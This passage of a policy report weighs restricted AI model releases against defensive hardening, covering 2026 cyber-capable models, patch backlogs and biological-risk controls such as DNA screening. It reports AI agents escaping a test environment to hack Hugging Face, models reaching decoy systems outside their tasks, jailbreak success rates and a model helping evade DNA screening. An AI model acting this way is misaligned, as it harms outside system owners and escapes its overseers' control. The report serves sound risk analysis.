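In the baseline example, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute model, and defenders wait 1.43. After one year, the chance of still having no substitute is 39% for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders, so release helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. The result reverses if sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. Release then helps those attackers 3.7 times as much as it helps defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full benefit in either case, because they would otherwise have almost no access.

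Withholding therefore achieves less the faster sophisticated attackers can find a substitute. In a simplified version of the model, Commey calculates the speed at which release becomes better. First suppose that these attackers could never find a substitute, and let L be the net loss to society from releasing the model instead of withholding it. Then let θ be L divided by all the harm they would do if they had the model permanently. Release is better once their rate exceeds

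λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ),

where ρ is the rate at which the model discounts future years. With ρ at the baseline value of 0.35 and θ at 0.6, λ* is 0.525 a year, an average wait of 1.9 years. Release is then better if attackers would find a substitute sooner than that on average. If θ is one or more, withholding is better however quickly they find one. This could easily be the case for a capability that lets many untrained people cause a catastrophe, because their attacks and the impossibility of recalling the model both add to L.

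A head start for selected defenders works only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders complete deployment at a rate of μ per year, the chance that they succeed within a head start of τ years is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate.

| Average time defenders need | Average time attackers need | Chance with a 4-month head start | With 1 year | With no time limit |
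|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 50% | 70% | 72% |
| 2 years | 12.6 months | 13% | 26% | 34% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 9% | 11% | 11% |

In the last row, extending the head start from four months to a year barely helps, because attackers have usually found a substitute by then. A government would do better to speed up deployment.

Commey then compares four policies: withholding the model, giving it to selected defenders first, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with few safeguards. With the baseline inputs, giving it to defenders first is best, slightly ahead of publishing immediately with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, publishing with safeguards is best in 44%, defenders first in 31%, withholding in 18%, and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. These shares depend on the chosen inputs and are not probabilities. Withholding is best in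 32% of combinations when the range of inputs is wider, and in 8% when it is narrower.

The model is most useful for identifying what a government would need to find out. No one has measured how long attackers or defenders would need to obtain a substitute, how quickly defenders can turn access into working protection, or how many attackers a public release would add. The model also takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input, so it can't show how much weight a government should give a small risk of an enormous loss. But its results undermine the assumption that withholding an AI model always delays attackers more than defenders.

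### Whether defenders get the time and use it

A delay can help only if someone notices the danger early enough. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a company that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell the government unless a law requires it to, especially after the sudden bans of June 2026. A harsh restriction on one model could therefore shorten the warning for the next. A company that publishes its weights immediately may give no warning at all. Commey records that OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to release its largest version, whereas Meta and DeepSeek published Llama 3.1 and R1 on the day they announced them. If a model published this way were the first with a dangerous capability, there would be no time to prepare defences before its release.

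Defenders also need a model they can use. After an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Commey recounts that the models refused requests containing real attack code, so the staff ran an open-weight model on their own computers. This is a single case, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, but it shows that passing an identity check and having good intentions may not be enough to get help from a restricted model in an emergency.

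Companies that select the first defenders will probably choose large organisations they already know. An article in Lawfare lists the drawbacks of this managed access: the public waits longer for the benefits, outsiders can't easily check what developers claim about their models, and a gap opens between those who have the technology and those who don't. That gap also affects safety, because giving half the targets early access may prevent few attacks if attackers can switch to the organisations left out. Early access matters less for protective equipment or vaccines that scientists can develop without the restricted model.

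Even defenders who have access may not use it in time. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) finds that leading technology companies have strong reasons to adopt AI for defence, but that market incentives alone won't ensure they do so promptly. Government agencies may be even slower because of their procedures. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes AI-assisted reports of software flaws to the organisations that need to act on them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws. Without them, officials can't tell whether a delay is protecting people or merely giving a few companies early access.

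Commey would therefore tie the head start to results, such as tested patches and the number of protected systems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports this approach, since it treats the same model as acceptable or too dangerous to release depending on how resilient society is at the time. A release date that depends on results gives everyone who wants the model a reason to help defenders finish. But it also lets slow defenders hold up the release. A rival who publishes a comparable model will end the delay whether or not defences are ready.

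## Cyberattack: restricted models and software repair in 2026

In 2026, AI developers tried restriction and hardening together. They withheld their best flaw-finding models from the public, which limited the number of capable actors, N. They also gave those models to selected defenders, whose software repairs lower the success probability, s. This plan should work better for software than for most fields, because a company can repair a flaw once and send the patch to millions of computers.

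### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, after using it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead offered it to 11 partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defensive work, such as searching code for flaws and testing their own networks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. It also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers and would have to deal with many of the model's findings.

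In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers to the power, water and healthcare industries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new total of about 200 organisations is still small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expects to need such tools. But when a large supplier repairs its software, every customer who installs the update benefits.

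OpenAI had several levels of access to GPT-5.5 in May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. The public version kept its usual refusals, while a middle level relaxed them for defensive work. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the least restricted version, went only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

The sudden US restrictions in June also changed who had access. Anthropic took its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and Anthropic got permission to return Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026) puts that group at around 100 US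 organisations. The order had kept Mythos 5 from defenders as well as attackers for two weeks, and defenders abroad had to wait longer.

In September OpenAI restricted only part of a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which none of its earlier models had reached. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders.

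The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests when testers tried to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Refusing at this rate works only if the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

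By autumn both companies had opened their schemes to more defenders. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for any of them. All three include the newer Mythos 5.1. On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for some customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for organisations that test defences by simulating attacks. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) lists the conditions, which include stricter identity and account security checks and extra monitoring. Monitoring can also worry honest users. When OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, some feared that OpenAI would use their work to train competing products. The company then said they could still opt out of training.

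### What the models could do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had ever completed it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

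AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since two versions that each had a 45% chance of success would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done. The improvement was probably real, and it came without the launch of a new model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave the newer version to its partners.

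AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. These would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices Anthropic set for partners after their free use ran out, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. An expert paid $200 an hour would charge $4,000 for 20 hours, so the model was not obviously cheaper than a skilled attacker. The danger was that someone without those skills could buy them and run many copies of the model at once.

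The simulations were easier than many real networks because they had no defenders watching for an attack and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. These caveats are less reassuring for the schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan describe as under-defended in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

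### From a reported flaw to a patch

By 22 May, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had repaired in total.

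Organisations that own their code can repair it quickly. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source repairs usually take longer because whoever finds a flaw must report it privately to a maintainer, who has to find time to understand it and write a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

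Anthropic itself has searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
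| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Patches that users have installed | no figure | no figure |

The share doubled, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic added about 150 reports a week while maintainers patched about 23 flaws. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Not every report needs a patch, since Anthropic sent 3,225 without an outside check and some real flaws are not worth fixing. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release unannounced. If half the backlog needed no further work, clearing the rest would still take almost two years.

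In May Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The average for the whole backlog is probably longer, because this figure covers only finished repairs and so leaves out the slow ones. At that time maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

Checking the findings is another bottleneck. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. About 28,000 others had reached neither an outside firm nor a maintainer.

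The counts also have problems. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reports were duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared Anthropic's summary figures with its detailed list about five months into the project and found 421 patched flaws in the summary but only 202 in the list. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude considered 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he drew these figures from public records. If the maintainers' ratings are right, the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests, and volunteers are spending scarce time on reports that exaggerate the danger.

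Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, could reduce some of this waste. The White House announced it on 14 July, 14 weeks after Glasswing began. If several companies find the same flaw, the clearinghouse could combine their reports so that the maintainer reads only one. It could also send the most urgent cases first. Someone would still have to write the patch, and without figures on the speed of repairs, Gold Eagle's effect on s is still unknown.

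OpenAI reports a better repair record for GPT-6 Cyber. The company says the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. According to Johnson, OpenAI reported all of these flaws and the software's owners patched them. The record differs from Anthropic's 12% partly because OpenAI announced its results after the repairs. Firefox and Linux also have far more developers than most of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list.

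A few months after Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview, a newer model found dozens more. Some may have been in new code, but the first search probably missed others. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain the advantage once they have found most of the flaws in a system. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in Firefox, let alone in less carefully maintained software, so nobody can tell how close defenders are to that point.

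### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects a computer only after somebody installs it. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not mean users have widely installed the patches, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an installation figure. If maintainers have patched 12% of the reported flaws and a typical user has installed half of those patches, that user is protected against only 6% of the reported flaws.

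A patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, so publishing one can increase the danger for people who install it late. Landolt and colleagues report that the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Suppose attackers need one day to do this, a phone updates itself overnight, and a hospital takes 90 days to approve the update. The phone is safe in time, but the hospital is exposed for 89 days to attackers who could not have found the flaw by themselves. Software companies usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, but the delay helps less when a model can work out those details from the patch.

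Hospitals and utilities often delay patches for good reasons. They have to check that an update won't disable a scanner or a pump, and they can't shut down essential equipment whenever a patch arrives. Some old devices will never get a patch because the manufacturer no longer supports them. Adding suppliers to Glasswing makes a patch more likely, but the hospital still has to install it or replace the device.

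These organisations can partly protect themselves without relying on any single patch. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed records that help staff notice an intrusion. A hospital can also disconnect an old device from the internet. Such measures work against many flaws at once, including undiscovered ones. Hospitals could have started before April, since they don't need access to Mythos to take these steps. But they do need money and staff, which early access for software companies does not provide.

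### Whether others could find the same flaws

Restricting Mythos delays attackers only if they can't find the same flaws by other means. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and criticises Anthropic for asking the public to trust results whose details it withholds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports another sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results support this argument, since GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack as often as the April version of Mythos Preview.

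People outside Glasswing have also found some of the same flaws. According to VulnCheck, the company AISLE found and fixed one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. This shows that others could find these flaws, but not that they used a cheaper model, or any model.

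Stanford's Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made a similar argument about Fable 5. The Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that he reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic had presented Fable as the safer version, so his judgement does not establish how dangerous Mythos is without safeguards.

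Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was better than Anthropic's earlier models. Mozilla used it to fix more than ten times as many flaws as it had fixed with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. But Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and it had more experience with the tools. Anthropic says that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and are worse at exploiting them.

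A proper test would give several models, including open-weight ones, the same code and the same budget, without hints about where the flaws are. None of these comparisons did that. The evidence suggests that restricting Mythos did little to stop attackers from finding ordinary flaws. It may have done more to stop them from finding subtle flaws and linking several flaws into a complete attack.

### Whether the head start was long enough

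The length of the head start depends on what attackers needed. OpenAI had a roughly comparable model about a month after Glasswing began, but the public version refused dangerous requests and only vetted users got the least restricted version. An attacker who wanted a model without refusals or monitoring had to wait for an open-weight one. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which would put a match for the April version between early August and early November. In June, Anthropic gave a slower forecast, expecting many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

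Four months was enough for an organisation like Mozilla to find hundreds of flaws, repair them and send the update to users whose browsers install it automatically. It was too short for most open-source projects, which had patched only an eighth of the reported flaws after almost seven months. There are no figures for hospitals, utilities and other organisations that install updates slowly. If a maintainer finishes a patch three months after the report and a hospital installs it three months later, the repair takes six months, which is near the end of AISI's range. Replacing equipment, where that is needed, would take longer than any of these estimates.

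More time alone would not have helped the open-source projects much. At 23 patches a week, another four months would add about 400 patches, or 9% of the November backlog. Doubling the pace of repair from late May to early November would have added about 530 more without further delay. This supports Commey's proposal to tie a head start to what defenders have repaired, and it suggests that extra money should first pay people who review reports and write patches.

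The restriction may still have been worthwhile. Without it, unskilled attackers could have used Mythos Preview in April, when maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws it could find. The restriction also gave companies and governments several months' warning of what such models can do. The voluntary US process that began in June allows a government review of at most 30 days before release, which would have given them much less time.

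It is too early to say how many attacks the delay prevented. We would need to know how many people would have misused the model, which of their attacks they could have carried out with GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model instead, and how many of the remaining flaws lead to anything important. A few months with few attacks would not answer the question either, because attackers can save a flaw for later. The most useful missing figure is the share of important computers that have installed each patch. Software suppliers could collect much of that data without waiting for an attack.

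### Accidents among the few holders

Keeping N small does not prevent accidents by the companies that remain. OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July after escaping from their test environment. Johnson reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were involved in a series of unauthorised hacks over the summer. No outsider had stolen or misused these models, and every proposal for restriction would let OpenAI keep them.

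These accidents count toward the attempt rate, a, in the hazard sum. For example, if a developer runs 10,000 cyber tests a year and one in 1,000 leads an agent to attack an outside system, that developer accounts for ten attempts a year, as many as 1,000 people who each try once in a hundred years. Most such accidents would do little damage, because the agent is usually pursuing a narrow test goal. But the developer has the most capable models, so each attempt may be more likely to succeed than an amateur's.

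Better containment inside the companies can reduce this risk, which customer checks and chip controls can't. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra made work on monitoring and containment more urgent. The company later trained GPT-6 Cyber with a simulation of the incident to teach it which systems it may access.

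The National CIO Review reported that in one set of tests without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach decoy systems outside its task 56% of the time, while Astra stayed within its task. Astra's result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that the model will behave as well elsewhere. Patching outside systems still helps, because it makes them harder to break into whether the attacker is a criminal or a model that has strayed beyond an AI company's test.

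## Biological attack: slow defences and physical bottlenecks

Defences against disease are usually slower than software repairs. A vaccine takes months or years to develop, and people then have to receive it one at a time. A contagious disease can also keep spreading after the attacker has stopped, so one successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Slow defences and contagion both make it harder to lower *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, before many people have the capability. But a biological attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, so cheap AI adds capable actors only to the extent that it can replace these.

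### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other half had the internet without AI.

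Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), too few successes for the difference to mean much. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

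The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion because the work proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On the one task with enough successes to compare, people who used the models more did no better than people who used them less.

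A small gain could still matter if it repeated at every stage of an attack. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) illustrates this with data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people, half of them helped by a chatbot, wrote plans for five stages of a biological attack. Walsh treated the accuracy of the plans for each stage as the chance of succeeding at that stage and multiplied the five chances together, as in Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain. The overall chance of success was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it, a difference that requires a gain of only about 28% per stage. Walsh calls the scenario theoretical because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In the laboratory trial, the estimated gain for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, no larger than for a single task, but nine successes are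 too few to rule out compounding.

The trial didn't test later models, which would probably make the gain larger. However, Hong and colleagues found the materials and set up the laboratory for the participants, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. They warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### Tests of newer models

AI companies now let outsiders test some models for biological risks before release. In April 2026 SecureBio, which runs such tests, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat every human expert on its biology questions. The results were less conclusive on tasks the model had to carry out itself. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the next model scored higher than any earlier one on three of four knowledge tests.

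These scores are weaker evidence of danger than they seem. The models in the novice trial could already outperform experts on biology tests, yet few of the people using them finished the work. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. A better model could help with both, so a higher score still makes it harder for a company to rule out that its model gives novices meaningful help.

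Companies usually set their safety thresholds by that standard, so a company can reach its own threshold even when a trial finds no significant benefit. Outsiders have begun to check these judgements. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and describes its review as the first of its kind (listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*).

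### How Righetti estimates the risk

Righetti, also a senior author of the novice trial, offers a way to turn such findings into a risk estimate. He multiplies six estimates, most of them made separately for biology PhDs, science graduates and everyone else, to get the expected deaths per year from epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups.

| Estimate | Place in the hazard sum | Effect of AI in his main scenario |
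|---|---|---|
| Number of people in each group | N | none |
| Share who could make a virus | N | doubles for biologists, rises about tenfold for the others |
| Share who would be caught or stopped | s | none |
| Share who would try in a given year | a | doubles for non-biologists |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, about 20% | s | none |
| Deaths in such an epidemic, about 2.5 million | damage | none |

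The number of people who could engineer a virus rises 11-fold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because the newly capable people are less likely to try than the biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase Righetti values at about $100 billion. His reviewers' median was 8,000 deaths. His 90% range is about 1,000 to 305,000, so the estimate indicates the order of magnitude at best.

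Righetti defines this scenario as one in which a trial confirms that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and experts judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The novice trial suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of the first condition. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by the estimated gain of 1.32 adds about two percentage points, and using the top of the interval, 2.35, adds about nine. The participants' task was also easier than the one in Righetti's condition. But nine points is close enough to ten that the result is weak evidence about models a year newer.

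### Laboratories, equipment and motive

People who work in laboratories tend to be less worried about biological attacks than people who study AI. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked: Why are Attacks So Rare?*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals who consider biological weapons hard to make and ineffective. An attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads, or easily protect his own side. For almost any practical aim, a bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable. AI also makes bombings and shootings easier to plan, so it may not make biological weapons relatively more attractive. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001.

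The difficulty of controlling a disease lowers the attempt rate, *a*, among attackers with practical aims. It deters Bostrom's apocalyptic residual much less, since someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care whether the disease can be controlled.

Olvera also asked two experts how many Americans could misuse a viral genome. Matthew Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many if the private sector is included. Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and estimated that one in ten knows how to do the hardest laboratory step, one in ten laboratories has the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for long enough, which leaves 40 to 70 people. The experts disagreed mainly about how hard that laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice the work.

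Montague's filters show how a physical bottleneck limits N. If AI taught the hardest step to everyone in his starting group, the number of capable people would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700. Cheaper AI could not raise it further, because the other two filters concern equipment and access. Olvera warns that robotics and automated laboratories could weaken these limits by reducing the skill an attacker needs. The limit on N would then depend on whether the companies running these laboratories check their customers.

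### Screening of DNA orders

Many ways of making an engineered virus involve ordering synthetic DNA. Wormuth, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls this the point "where digital ideas become physical reality". Suppliers that screen orders check them against a database of dangerous sequences. Screening lowers s. It can also lower a if suppliers report suspicious orders to the police, because each attempt then carries a risk of arrest.

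The US government first issued guidance on screening in 2010, as voluntary best practice, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, before they had taken full effect. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

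NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy under which anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must check every customer, screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and report flagged orders. New machines must run only jobs that the software has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

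The main gap is that the rules depend on federal funding, which a terrorist does not need. An estimated 25% of legitimate US research on human pathogens also has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress would widen the rules. The Senate version, introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Neither bill had become law as of mid-November.

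*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes scientists who welcome it but see further weaknesses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part on time.

Screening is less advanced in other countries. According to Big Think, by December 2025 a global map of DNA companies had identified 69 that definitely screened orders and 16 that did not, while the practices of more than 600 were unknown. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, add that many suppliers in poorer countries are not required to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand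 have their own initiatives. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that US rules could lead more foreign suppliers to screen, because they want American customers.

Suppliers bear most of the cost of screening. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. Because a competitor that skips it may win the sale, he and other suppliers want the government to require all suppliers to screen.

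How much screening lowers s depends on what attackers know. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) lists goals for 2030 set in IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised the order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being stopped (0.8 × 0.9). For an attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen, the chance would be close to zero, so another goal is to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

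### Detection, masks and clean air

Screening is meant to stop an attack before it starts. Early detection begins to help once people are infected, so it mainly reduces the damage. It also lowers s, for the event Righetti counts, if the response ends an outbreak before 10,000 people have died. If each infected person infects three others and each round takes a week, an outbreak noticed two weeks earlier is a ninth as large when the response begins. Britain has promised £100 million for a new laboratory to detect and track biological threats. A country can set up monitoring in a few years at a similar cost, but it only helps if someone acts on the warning.

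Masks and clean indoor air can slow a disease before anyone has identified it. They work against many airborne diseases, which partly answers Sotos's worry that every attack needs its own defence. Even a partial defence can be far more valuable than it looks if it works in every round of infection, because its effect compounds. In the same example, one case leads to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round. If masks and better ventilation halve the number of people each case infects, from 3 to 1.5, the tenth round has only about 58. If they cut that number below one, the outbreak dies out.

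At $30 for a reusable mask, a government could buy masks for ten million essential workers for $300 million and store them until they were needed. Cleaning the air in most public buildings would take much longer, because thousands of owners would each have to pay for and install equipment. Both measures mainly reduce damage, but they also lower s if they are widespread enough to stop an outbreak while it is small.

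### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines are slower still. In 2020 scientists took about 11 months to go from the published genome of the Covid-19 virus to the first approved vaccines. That was exceptionally fast, and the US programme to speed them up cost more than $10 billion. An unchecked outbreak that doubled every week would grow from one case to a billion in 30 weeks. A vaccine that arrives after 11 months can therefore save many lives only if masks, clean air or distancing have slowed the spread until then.

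As Walsh explains, screening affects the probability of an attack and vaccines affect its consequences. But a vaccine given beforehand can lower s by keeping an outbreak from starting. This requires knowing which disease to expect or having a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses, and nobody can say when scientists will have one for each important family.

Unlike screening, these slow defences are useful even if nobody attacks. Gronvall regards screening as necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness because they would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. A government can therefore justify much of their cost without settling how likely a biological attack is.

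### Controlling materials instead of models

The price of AI does not affect whether a DNA supplier refuses an order. If the price of a model that can coach a novice through a biological attack falls from $100,000 to $10, chip controls and customer checks on AI become much harder to enforce, but DNA screening still involves the same number of suppliers. This is the strongest reason to think that hardening can keep up in biology even though medical defences are slow.

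Screening can weaken, however. DNA synthesis is moving from a few companies to benchtop machines in laboratories, and Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. AI can also help people get past the checks. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards did better than any earlier model on SecureBio's test of this, although the method it found would be inconvenient in practice. Monrad and colleagues therefore think many current screening systems may need updating. They are optimistic about better software but admit that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped, so their organisation, Sentinel Bio, is starting work on other physical control points, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

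Righetti's figures allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. A perfect restriction on AI would keep the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15% instead of 1.05%. Without it, screening that stopped 72% of attempts would lower the chance from 1.05% to about 0.29%. Detection, masks and clean air that halved the chance of an attack becoming an epidemic would lower it further to about 0.15%, matching the perfect restriction. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect of these defences, because it assumes that attackers choose suppliers at random and that every attacker orders DNA, and because Righetti's starting figures already include some chance of getting caught. But the comparison is also generous to restriction, because it assumes that restriction would work perfectly.

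### What a delay is worth

A month of delay allows less preparation in biology than in software. If medical defences take five years to halve s, a one-year delay still leaves s at 87% of its original value. By this measure, keeping a dangerous biology model private for a few months achieves almost nothing.

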